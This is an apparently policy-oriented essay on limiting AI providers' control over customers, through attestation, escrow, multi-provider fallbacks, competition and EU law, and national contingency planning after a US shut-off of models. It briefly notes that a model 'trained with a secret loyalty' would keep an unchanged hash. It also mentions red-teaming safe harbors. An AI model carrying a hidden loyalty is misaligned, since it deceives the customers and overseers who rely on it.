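A snapshot stays fixed only as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it, and statistical tests can catch only some breaches. Attestation could give customers stronger assurance that the model is the same. When the sealed program starts, it would calculate the hash of the weights and include it in the signed statement. The agency would compare this hash with the one it recorded when it first tested the model.

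A hash of the main weights alone could have missed the hidden limits on Fable 5, because imposing them did not require replacing those weights. The measurement has to cover everything that would go into one of Forethought's proposed "system specs". The provider would then have to announce even small repairs, which is a burden. An unchanged hash also doesn't show that a model is honest, since a model trained with a secret loyalty would keep the same hash.

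A provider might also serve one version to nearly everyone and another to a few targets. To make that harder, it can publish the hash of every version in a log that it can extend but not edit, and customers' software can refuse any server whose version isn't in the log. Apple's system works this way. The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes, so a customer can check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is roughly a million). Outsiders have to compare their copies of the log to make sure the provider isn't showing different logs to different people.

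Such a log makes it risky for the provider to change a model secretly, but it does not prevent open changes. The provider can still list a worse model in the log and retire the better one the agency was using.

### Keeping a model after a refusal

An organisation can send all its requests through a small program that forwards them to any of several providers. If one provider refuses, an administrator can switch to another by changing a single setting. Running the program in-house avoids depending on a commercial gateway. The organisation still has to write and test instructions for each model, and the arrangement fails if one government can stop all the providers.

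Some developers will install a closed model on the customer's premises. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini that can run there without an internet connection. Anthropic could neither alter nor shut down the Pentagon's copies of Claude, which suggests how strongly this arrangement can limit a provider's control. But the customer pays for the machines whether or not it uses them.

Sealed hardware could make developers more willing to let customers run models on their own machines, because it stops customers from reading and copying the weights. It can also let the developer cut off the service. If the machine has to fetch a key from the developer each time it restarts, the developer can refuse to send one, and the service will end at the next power cut. A customer should therefore ask how long the machine can run, and how often it can restart, without contacting anyone.

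Under an escrow agreement, an independent custodian holds a copy of the weights and releases it under specified conditions, such as the developer going bankrupt or ending the service without notice. Companies have long used escrow for ordinary software. For a model, the deposit must also include the tokenizer, the code to run it and a set of test results, and the custodian should run the model to find any missing files before the copy is needed.

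The developer's main worry would be a leak, which nobody could reverse. To guard against one, the developer could encrypt the weights and split the key among five custodians so that any three could rebuild it but any two would learn nothing. If each custodian has a 10% chance of being unavailable, at least three will be available 99.1% of the time. If each has a 5% chance of being dishonest, there is about a 0.1% chance that three or more are dishonest. These figures assume that the custodians act independently, so they should be in different countries.

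Escrow would still do little for most customers who are refused service. A bankruptcy is easy to prove, but a provider that drops the agency for an alleged breach will deny that this triggers the escrow agreement, and the agency could close before the dispute is settled. A government could also forbid the release. Developers of the most capable models have little reason to sign such agreements unless a very large customer or a law makes them. A customer that keeps an open-weight model as a fallback needs no permission to use it beyond the model's licence.

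### A plan for an organisation of 2,000 people

Suppose an insurance company has 2,000 employees who each use 40,000 tokens per working day, or 80 million in all. Without a model, each employee would lose half an hour a day, which at $50 an hour would cost the company $50,000 a day. The prices below are illustrative, as in the earlier examples.

The insurer should separate its work by how confidential it is. Ordinary drafting can go to a hosted model on standard terms. For claims files, which contain medical records, it should apply for OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring scheme. Even if all its traffic went through the scheme, a month's text would be about 7 gigabytes and cost less than a dollar a month to store, not counting the cloud company's charges for reading and writing. Willing advises buyers to ask whether zero retention also covers metadata and safety signals. If both providers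 turned the insurer down, it could run the claims work on its own server for about $220,000 a year. That expense would be unreasonable for the translation agency, but it comes to $110 for each of the insurer's employees.

Next, the insurer should connect to two hosted providers through one internal program. This might cost $40,000 a year for a fifth of an engineer's time and regular testing. If the main provider is down for 0.5% of working hours, the insurer loses about 1.1 days a year, worth $55,000. Switching providers during outages would recover most of that, so the second provider would probably pay for itself even if neither provider ever refused service.

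The insurer keeps the weights of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own disks as a fallback in case both providers stop service. Sending the 1.4 terabytes of weights to a rented server takes about three hours at a gigabit per second, so the insurer should keep a second copy with the cloud company whose machines it would rent, preferably one that a different government controls.

The insurer should hold a drill once a year. An administrator blocks both hosted providers for 50 employees. Two engineers rent two servers, check the hash of the stored weights, load the weights, switch the internal program to the rented servers and run the insurer's private tests. They also replay saved requests at the rate of the busiest hour. If that hour has a fifth of the day's tokens and a quarter of those are output, the servers must together produce about 1,100 tokens per second. The 50 employees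 then do their normal work and report what fails.

| Cost of one drill | |
|---|---|
| Two rented servers for a day | $1,920 |
| Two engineers for two days each, at $700 a day | $2,800 |
| One lost hour for each of 50 employees | $2,500 |
| Total | $7,220 |

Suppose the insurer would need 20 working days to get an untested fallback running, but only one day if it had practised. In a real cut-off, the drill would save about $950,000. If the chance of a government stopping two American providers is 1% a year, the figure used earlier, the average saving is $9,500 a year, slightly more than the drill costs. A drill with 200 employees would cost $14,720, which is more than the average saving, though a hospital might reasonably still want one.

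In an emergency, the cheapest way to use an open-weight model would be through a commercial host, at about $400 a day for all 80 million tokens. The rented servers cost $1,920 a day but let the insurer control the model and its filters. Both options cost far less than the $50,000 a day the insurer would otherwise lose.

### The measures compared

Most of these measures need the provider's consent, because only the provider can seal its servers, publish its hashes or deposit its weights. Few of them help if the provider refuses to serve a customer. The most dependable of those few are a second supplier and an open-weight fallback, which the customer can arrange without the first provider's help.

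| Measure | Seeing use | Changing the model | Setting the terms | Withdrawing access | Needs the provider's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay and anonymous credentials | Hides who is asking, not the text | Makes one customer harder to target | Makes one customer harder to target | No help against a general cut-off | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hides the text | No help | Makes rules on content hard to enforce | No help | Yes |
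| Confidential computing | Hides the text if the hardware and code are sound | Helps only if the attestation covers the model | No help | No help | Yes |
| The two monitoring schemes | Hide the text from staff, not from the scanning software | No help | No help | No help | Yes, by application |
| Snapshot | No help | Prevents changes to the weights until it shuts down | No help | No help | Yes |
| Attested hashes and a public log | No help | Expose secret changes | Expose hidden limits, if the measurement covers them | No help | Yes |
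| Several providers | Splits the records among them | Lets the customer switch | Lets the customer choose between terms | Helps unless all refuse together | No, beyond ordinary accounts |
| Closed weights on the customer's premises | Hide everything if the machine is offline | Prevent changes until the next version | The contract still applies | Help unless the developer controls the key | Yes |
| Weights in escrow | No help | Preserve an old version | No help | Help only in the agreed circumstances | Yes |
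| Tested open-weight fallback | Hides everything on the user's own hardware | Prevents changes | Leaves only the licence | Protects the downloaded version | No |

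## Limiting the provider's control by law

A law can impose duties that a provider would not accept voluntarily. Lawmakers could require providers to serve everyone on equal terms, as they once required of railways. They could stop a dominant provider from shutting out its rivals, or require any provider that drops a customer to give notice and reasons and offer a fair appeal. European law already imposes some of these duties, though few of them clearly cover hosted models.

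### Serving everyone on the same terms

A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, people or messages for the public. The law requires it to serve anyone who can pay, charge reasonable prices and not discriminate unreasonably. English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. To decide whether a business is a common carrier, American courts usually ask whether it offers its service to everyone alike and whether its customers decide what it carries.

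Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to almost anyone with a credit card, so they arguably meet the first condition. They fit the second poorly, because a model writes its own words instead of passing on the customer's, as a telephone company does. Even broadband companies, which resemble carriers much more closely, aren't bound by these duties. In January 2025 a US appeals court classed broadband as an "information service", so it struck down the federal net neutrality rules that required broadband companies to treat all internet traffic equally. A hosted model fits that description at least as well, so an American regulator would probably need a new statute to impose carrier duties on model providers.

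*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) drafts a legal rule that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to model versions. The provider's own products and the firms it invests in would count as customers. OpenAI's startup fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which sells legal software that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups.

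The draft would also stop providers from using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer, and from charging customers for switching models. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. If the translation agency's provider began selling translation, it would have to offer the agency the same model, speed and price that its own translation business gets. Read strictly, the rule might stop a provider from selling translations made with a model it withheld from customers.

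Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That isn't certain. Anthropic could have argued that Windsurf was not "similarly situated" to other customers because Anthropic's main rival was about to buy it. The draft includes no right to notice or appeal, so a customer with a good case could lose its service while a court decided what "similarly situated" meant.

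Publishing prices can also help a few large sellers keep prices high. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete firms actually charged, hoping to increase competition, but average prices rose 15–20% within a year. Model providers already publish list prices, but secret discounts for large customers may help make them compete.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) consider equal access harder to enforce than structural separation, which bars a firm from certain lines of business. To enforce equal access, a regulator must examine prices and service levels, or wait for complaints from firms that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. An example of separation is the 1906 US law that barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that a railway could not favour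 its own coal over a competitor's.

A supplier that sells a rival product can profit from cutting off a customer, and separating the two businesses would also remove that incentive. But separating OpenAI's models from ChatGPT would break up a service that hundreds of millions of people use. Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose separating cloud companies from the businesses that run on them. Separated suppliers could still refuse customers for other reasons, so the law would also have to require equal access.

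They also suggest a common API, so that software written for one model could query another. This would make it easier to leave a provider without anyone having to prove unfair treatment. It would be of limited help to the agency, which would still have to rewrite its instructions and test the new model's translations.

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), a commentary for Brookings, makes a similar proposal. Providers could not cut off a customer for competing with them elsewhere, or slow down rivals while giving their own applications faster service. These rules would protect software companies such as Windsurf more than the agency, unless the agency's provider started offering translation.

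### When a firm must deal with a rival

Competition law can sometimes force a dominant firm to supply a rival, but American courts rarely do so. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. After years of selling a joint pass with Highlands, the larger company ended it and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for its three mountains, even at full price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had apparently given up profitable sales to hurt a rival.

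In *Trinko* (2004), the court rejected a claim that the telephone company Verizon had given rivals poor service on its local network. It described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of antitrust liability. Verizon shared its network with rivals only because a telecommunications statute required it to, and regulators were already enforcing that statute.

A model provider that cuts off one customer while selling to everyone else looks more like the company in *Aspen Skiing*. But the customer must first prove monopoly power, and US courts usually look for a market share well above half. In 2025 Anthropic had 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to an investor's estimate that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. They warn of a "serial monopoly", in which one developer after another dominates for a few months after releasing a new model. A lawsuit would have difficulty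 addressing dominance that shifts this quickly. The FTC, for example, sued Facebook almost eight years after the company cut off Vine.

European competition law is somewhat more promising. In a 2025 case about Google's refusal to support a car-charging app on Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that a dominant firm's refusal can be unlawful even if the rival could survive without access, provided the firm built its platform for others to use. A model API meets that condition, but the customer must still prove that the provider is dominant, and the provider can try to justify its refusal.

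The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of the delay by setting duties in advance for very large platforms, called gatekeepers. For example, gatekeepers may not use their business customers' private data to compete with those customers. The Act applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines and app stores. Generative AI is not listed, and Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend the Act to it.

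Some AI products might still fall under an existing category, but Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, found gaps. An AI shopping agent can buy from a retailer without a contract with it, so the agent may not count as an intermediary. A chatbot that answers without citing websites may not count as a search engine. Adding generative AI to the list would not guarantee access either, because the Act's duty to offer fair access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks.

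### What European law already requires

Three other EU laws protect people and firms that depend on online services. The Commission proposed changes to two of them in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

| Law | Main protection | Does it cover a model API? | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Reasons for a suspension and, on platforms, a right to complain | Doubtful | None in this package |
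| Platform-to-business regulation | 30 days' notice of termination, with reasons | Almost certainly not | Repeal of many articles, though the notice rule would survive for now |
| Data Act | A right to switch providers | Unsettled | Exemptions for some older contracts |

The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give reasons when it suspends someone over content they supplied. The service must tell the person which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision. Online platforms, except small ones, must also accept complaints for at least six months after the decision, and they can't use software alone to decide them. The user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body.

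These duties suit social media better than chatbots. A hosting service stores information for its users, and a chatbot that keeps their files and conversations probably counts as one, at least in part. But a service is an online platform only if it also spreads users' information to the public, and a chatbot does not do this with private conversations. Someone banned from ChatGPT therefore has a fairly good claim to reasons and a weaker one to the complaints procedure. An API customer with zero data retention has the weakest claim, since the provider stores almost nothing for it. Classifying ChatGPT's web search as a search engine would not strengthen these claims, because the Act's duties on large search engines mainly concern risk assessments, audits and researchers' access to data.

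The European Union's platform-to-business regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), comes closest to what the agency needs. Under Article 4, reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, a service that terminates a business user must give 30 days' notice and its reasons, with exceptions that include repeated breaches of the terms. But the regulation covers services that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores. It excludes platforms that don't intermediate direct transactions between them, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law. A firm that sells through a store inside a chatbot might be covered, but the agency isn't, because it uses Claude to do its work, not to find customers.

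The Commission proposed repealing this regulation but keeping the notice rule until the end of 2032. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), deletes many other articles but keeps the notice rule. Both versions keep the definitions that the Digital Markets Act borrows. Keeping them largely answers Göhsl's worry that repeal would leave a gap in that Act, but it also removes the pressure to update them for AI.

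The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Two weeks earlier, groups in the European Parliament still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Council and Parliament must agree before the rules can change.

Since September 2025, the Data Act has let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and normally move their data within another 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. The Next Web points out that nobody has ruled on whether a model API counts as a cloud service under the Act. Even if it does, the agency could take its files and saved instructions but could not expect to get the model. These rights apply when the customer decides to leave, so they give the customer no extra time when the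 provider ends the service.

Another part of the Act presumes that certain contract terms, such as a right to terminate at unreasonably short notice, are unfair if one firm imposes them on another. This might help the agency, but it covers only terms about data, and a provider would argue that a contract for translations is not about data.

The Council's June draft would exempt custom-made services from most switching duties if the contract was signed by 12 September 2025, but their providers would still have to phase out switching charges. Smaller providers would face lighter rules for contracts signed by the same date. The draft would also allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early, as long as they didn't obstruct switching. A standard API is not custom-made, so the agency would keep whatever rights it has against a large provider.

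### Researchers and government orders

Researchers who look for flaws in a model often have to do what a criminal might do, such as trying to make it give dangerous instructions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argued that the risk of a ban or a lawsuit discourages this work. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model could reproduce frames from famous films.

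Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and not to close those people's accounts. Someone outside the company, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals. Without vetting, criminals would call themselves researchers, and a company that did the vetting itself would have an interest in excluding its critics.

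A voluntary promise is also easy to withdraw. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because it thought the obstacle to the research was the companies' control of their services. To protect researchers, lawmakers would therefore need to limit the companies' right to ban them as well as their right to sue.

Government orders need separate limits. A useful example is the temporary restraining order, which a US federal judge can issue without hearing the other side. It expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. An order to withdraw an AI model could expire in the same way unless the government showed a judge evidence of the danger. The government would state the order's legal basis, and both the provider and its customers could challenge it.

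Under such a rule, the government would have had to justify the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 four days before it lifted them. This would be a substantial change to American law. According to Just Security, the order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act. If so, the usual statute for challenging agency decisions does not apply, which leaves challengers with mainly constitutional claims.

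### One suspension, day by day

One rule for business customers could combine these ideas. A provider would have to give 30 days' notice before ending a service, but could suspend it immediately if it suspected serious harm. The table applies the rule to the earlier example of the agency translating a drug trial's file.

| Day | What happens | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A classifier flags three passages about making a drug, and the provider suspends the whole agency | Immediate suspension only for suspected serious harm |
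| 1 | The provider names the rule and the three requests, and admits that no person has read them | Reasons within a day, including any use of automation |
| 2 | The agency shows that all three came from one translator, and the provider restores everyone else | A suspension no wider than the evidence supports |
| 3 | The agency appeals and sends the court's letter hiring it | A free appeal to someone who did not make the decision |
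| 8 | The provider rejects the appeal because the letter could be a forgery | A written answer within five days |
| 9 | The agency asks for an outside review | A reviewer whom the provider can't choose or dismiss |
| 16 | The reviewer telephones the court, confirms the letter and finds for the agency | A binding decision within seven days |
| 17 | The provider restores the translator's access, deletes the flag and pays $6,000 | Compensation for the part of the suspension that was too wide |

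At the $3,000 a day used earlier, the agency loses $6,000 in the two days before most of its staff can work again, and recovers that money. If it had to wait 30 days for an answer, it would lose $90,000 and, under Anthropic's current terms, could recover none of it.

The main objection to such rules is that they might protect criminals. Here a criminal would get no extra time, because access stops on day 0. The greater risk is on day 2, when a fraudulent firm could blame one employee and keep using the model through the others, so the provider should be able to keep the whole firm suspended if its evidence points to the firm. If naming the flagged requests would help an attacker, the provider could tell the customer only the category and give the details to the reviewer.

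Ramzanali and Rajan's draft exempts action that providers take against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity. With no deadline to meet and no one reviewing its decision, a provider could use this exemption against any customer it disliked. The agency therefore needs a fair procedure even if providers have a duty to serve it.

### Free speech, incumbents and the state

American providers could challenge these laws as violations of their freedom of speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited the ability of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling, but the majority reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it chooses which posts to include in a feed. A model provider could make the same argument about the answers it trains a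 model to give.

That argument would be strong against a law that required Claude to answer questions about certain political topics. It is much weaker against a ban on charging two translation agencies different prices for the same service, since a price difference expresses very little. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool.

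A duty to give reasons is more open to legal challenge than a price rule. An appeals court blocked Florida's requirement that platforms explain each removal in detail, because it was likely to burden their speech too heavily. But a duty to explain account suspensions would apply to far fewer decisions, and the EU already requires platforms to explain both suspensions and removals.

Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals from the first half of 2026, at $50 an hour, the work would cost about $5 million. Anthropic can afford that, but a new host might not be able to afford even the lawyers to set up an appeals procedure. An exemption for small hosts, like the one for small platforms in the Digital Services Act, would reduce users' protection only slightly because small hosts can cut off few people.

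Utility rules carry a greater risk of this kind. The published terms that AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, filed with its regulator banned devices it had not supplied. In 1955 the regulator upheld AT&T's objection to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private. A court overturned the decision the next year. A regulator that approved model providers' terms might come to defend their bans on switching tools or on training small models.

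The state could also misuse its new powers. Ramzanali and Rajan do not settle which agency would enforce their law, but suggest the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission. A 2025 executive order put such independent agencies under closer White House supervision. The draft law also lets providers refuse to serve any firm on a federal list of security risks. A firm the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, might therefore lose its right to equal treatment when it most needed it.

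This is a good reason to prefer narrow rules that customers can enforce in court over a regulator with broad discretion to license providers or set their prices. A fixed notice period, for example, gives officials little to bargain with, whereas an agency that can approve or reject a provider's prices every year could use that power to get other things it wants, such as a change in what the model will say.

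## Planning for a country that relies on foreign providers

A country can require by law that providers give notice and reasons for cutting off access, but it cannot bind the foreign government that commands them. When the US order of June 2026 shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, no court outside the United States could have suspended the order. Government planners elsewhere therefore need to know what their country could lose, which public services would stop, and how long those services could run on a substitute.

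### What a country can lose

The obvious risk for a country that relies on foreign providers is losing the service. Two disputes from 2025 involved Microsoft's office software, but access to a hosted model could fail in the same way.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These accounts can both be true, because one is about Khan and the other is about the court, but neither establishes who closed his account. Either way, the American sanctions led to an official losing his email while the court he worked for was still a Microsoft customer.

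Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, is 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft cut off Nayara employees' access to email and other tools. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences, had received no notice, and had broken no American or Indian law. Microsoft restored the service within about a week and said it was discussing service continuity with the EU. An American company had stopped serving an Indian one because of a European decision, so planners should also consider governments in other places where the provider does a lot of business.

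A country can also lose control of its data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent. Under oath, he said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened and that Microsoft resists unfounded demands. The risk comes from the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in Paris.

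The third loss, influence over how the model behaves, is harder to notice. When Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, for example, a hospital in Lyon would have had more of its requests refused under an agreement that France had no part in.

### Finding out which services depend on whom

A list of the government's AI contracts is a start, but it will miss models built into other software. A hospital may buy a note-taking program from a local firm without knowing that the firm sends the recordings to an American model. The government can require every supplier to name the models and hosts it uses, then check the answers against network traffic. It can also block foreign providers for an hour, at a quiet time and with staff standing by, to see which services stop working. The invented register below shows what these checks might produce.

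| Service | Route to the model | Who could stop it | Time before serious harm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | Local software firm, then an American cloud company | The US | 1 day | Doctors type their own notes |
| Court translation | The translation agency, then an American developer | The US | 3 days | Human translators, if enough remain |
| Benefit claims | The ministry's own software, then an American developer | The US | 1 week | Staff decide claims more slowly |
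| Planning applications | A Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud | The US, through the cloud company | 1 month | The same model on another host |

The register lists four routes, but only one government appears in the third column. The last row is the easiest to fix because the planning office can move the same model weights to a domestic host.

### How governments responded to the shut-off

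The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. Britain asked for an exemption. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post report in which a US official called an exemption "completely illogical" because the order was meant to protect American technology. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Both sources were anonymous, but their accounts are consistent with the government's decision on 26 June to let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only for American companies and agencies.

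The refusal had some logic, since an attacker could exploit a weak safeguard as easily from a British account as from a Chinese one. But the same was true of American accounts, and Americans got their access back first.

The immediate damage was probably modest. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and financial firms found their tools disabled without warning, but they could still use older Claude models. Governments had more reason to worry about Mythos. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that, before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies that used it to look for flaws in their systems.

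At the G7 summit, several delegations discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of advanced AI on finance and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap between the countries inside it and everyone else.

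According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos after the controls ended, and was relying in the meantime on GPT-5.5-Cyber, another American model.

Much of the spending that followed built on governments' existing plans. The European Commission unveiled its proposals for reducing dependence on American technology a day before Canada announced its own strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), and Canada's announcement came eight days before the order. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, Newsday (2026) reported. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 46 countries putting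 public money into some 135 national AI projects.

Canada has gone furthest in making specific commitments in response to the shock. Two days after the order, Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In October his government committed up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments. The conditions listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) include keeping Cohere's headquarters in Canada and committing C$1.7 billion to computing there by 2030. None of the listed conditions requires Cohere to keep public services running in an emergency, the commitment a planner would want most.

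The November budget added a promise to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of domestic computing, partly by guaranteeing that someone will buy it. Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI capacity, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026).

An existing Canadian fund pays half of a company's computing costs, or 67% if the computing is Canadian, according to *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*. The company pays the remaining 50 cents on the dollar for foreign computing or 33 cents for Canadian, so a Canadian host can charge about 50% more than a foreign one at the same cost to the customer. This roughly indicates how much more Canada expects domestic computing to cost.

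### America's offer

The United States would prefer its allies to buy American systems. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which packages chips, software and models for friendly countries. Selected companies get faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit and diplomatic help with sales, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

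For a country with few engineers, buying a complete system on American credit may be the quickest way to get good AI. But the credit and faster licensing go to the seller, and a licence granted faster is not guaranteed to last. If every layer comes from companies under one government, that government can also stop the system at any layer. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios that the June order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off.

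Kerry's experience suggests the distrust will last either way. He was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance. The Obama administration added safeguards, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

### Comparing the options

The costs and times in this table are rough, and a country can combine several options.

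| Option | Cost | Time | What still depends on foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or contract guarantee | Little money, but probably concessions | Months to years | Everything, if the other side breaks its promise |
| American export package | High, though US credit can spread it | A year or more | Chips, models, updates and often the operator |
| Foreign closed model in a domestic data centre | Machines plus a licence fee | Months if the building exists | New versions, chips and perhaps the key |
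| Domestic hosting of open-weight models | About $22 million a year in the example below | Months | The next model and chips |
| National or regional model | About $15 million for one modest training run, billions to compete with the leaders | One to several years | Chips and often investors |
| Project shared by several countries | As above, but divided | Several years | Chips and the partners |

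A commercial contract can't override an order that binds the provider. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep a backup copy of its code in Switzerland. These promises are worth having, but even a fast lawsuit can take weeks, as Anthropic's against the Pentagon did. A treaty could bind the US government to give notice of any suspension and spare civilian services. The treaty would be more credible if the other country supplied something America needed, such as critical minerals or chipmaking equipment. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise argues that middle powers gain more from complementary strengths than from pursuing complete independence.

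The problem Carniaux described depends on who controls the data, so putting a foreign company's model in a domestic data centre doesn't solve it. France has tried to address it through Bleu, which is owned by the French firms Orange and Capgemini and runs Microsoft's cloud software with its own staff. That should make foreign data demands much harder to enforce, but Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates. A closed model that runs offline on the government's own machines gives stronger protection, if the developer will agree to it.

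Open-weight models are the fastest way to get a model that nobody abroad can switch off, though they are some months behind the leading closed models. Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) predicts that the shut-off will push countries towards them, much as American limits on chip sales pushed China to develop its own chips. Many of the best open models are Chinese. They have political biases from their training and may have hidden flaws, so a ministry should test its copy on sensitive subjects and keep it off the open internet. It could also keep a second model from another country, such as France's Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion weights and would need roughly 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight.

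A national model gives a country more say over languages and values. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with published weights, code and training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. A common rule puts training at six operations per weight per token, which gives:

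6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Switzerland's model took about 5.8 million chip-hours, assuming each chip performed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2.50 an hour, that comes to about $15 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. The model is unusually open but well behind the leading ones. India's government approved a larger programme in 2024, of about $1.2 billion, which gives developers cheap access to chips. In 2025 it chose the company Sarvam to build a model for Indian languages.

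Competing with the leaders costs far more than either. Meta alone has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, compared with the C$2 billion that Canada's government had committed to computing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep a real choice. Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha agreed to merge in September, subject to regulators' approval, according to Potter's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026). In any shared project, each country should hold a full copy of the weights and the code to run them, so that the partner with the data centre cannot do to the others what Washington did in June.

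None of these options removes the dependence on chips. Apertus was trained on chips from Nvidia, an American company that is also investing in Cohere. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. A country that bought from China's Huawei instead would depend on another government. Still, a ban on chip exports would give a country time to respond, while the loss of a hosted model would not.

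### Ninety days without foreign hosted models

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 500,000 public employees, and its register shows that 100,000 of them do work that can't wait 90 days. These figures are invented, but the prices and pattern of use are the same as in the insurer's plan. If each of these 100,000 employees uses 40,000 tokens per working day, together they use 4 billion tokens a day, and the machines must produce about 56,000 tokens per second in the busiest hour.

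If one eight-chip server running a large open-weight model can produce 2,500 tokens per second for many users at once, the country needs 23 servers. It buys 46 and divides them between two sites, so that either site can carry the whole load.

| Yearly cost | |
|---|---|
| 46 servers at $500,000, over four years | $5.8 million |
| Electricity | $0.9 million |
| 20 engineers | $3.0 million |
| Connecting and testing 300 services, at $40,000 each | $12.0 million |
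| Total | $21.7 million |

That is about $2.20 per person, and more than half of it pays for connecting and testing services. If a government bought the 46 servers but skipped the testing, its hospitals couldn't use them.

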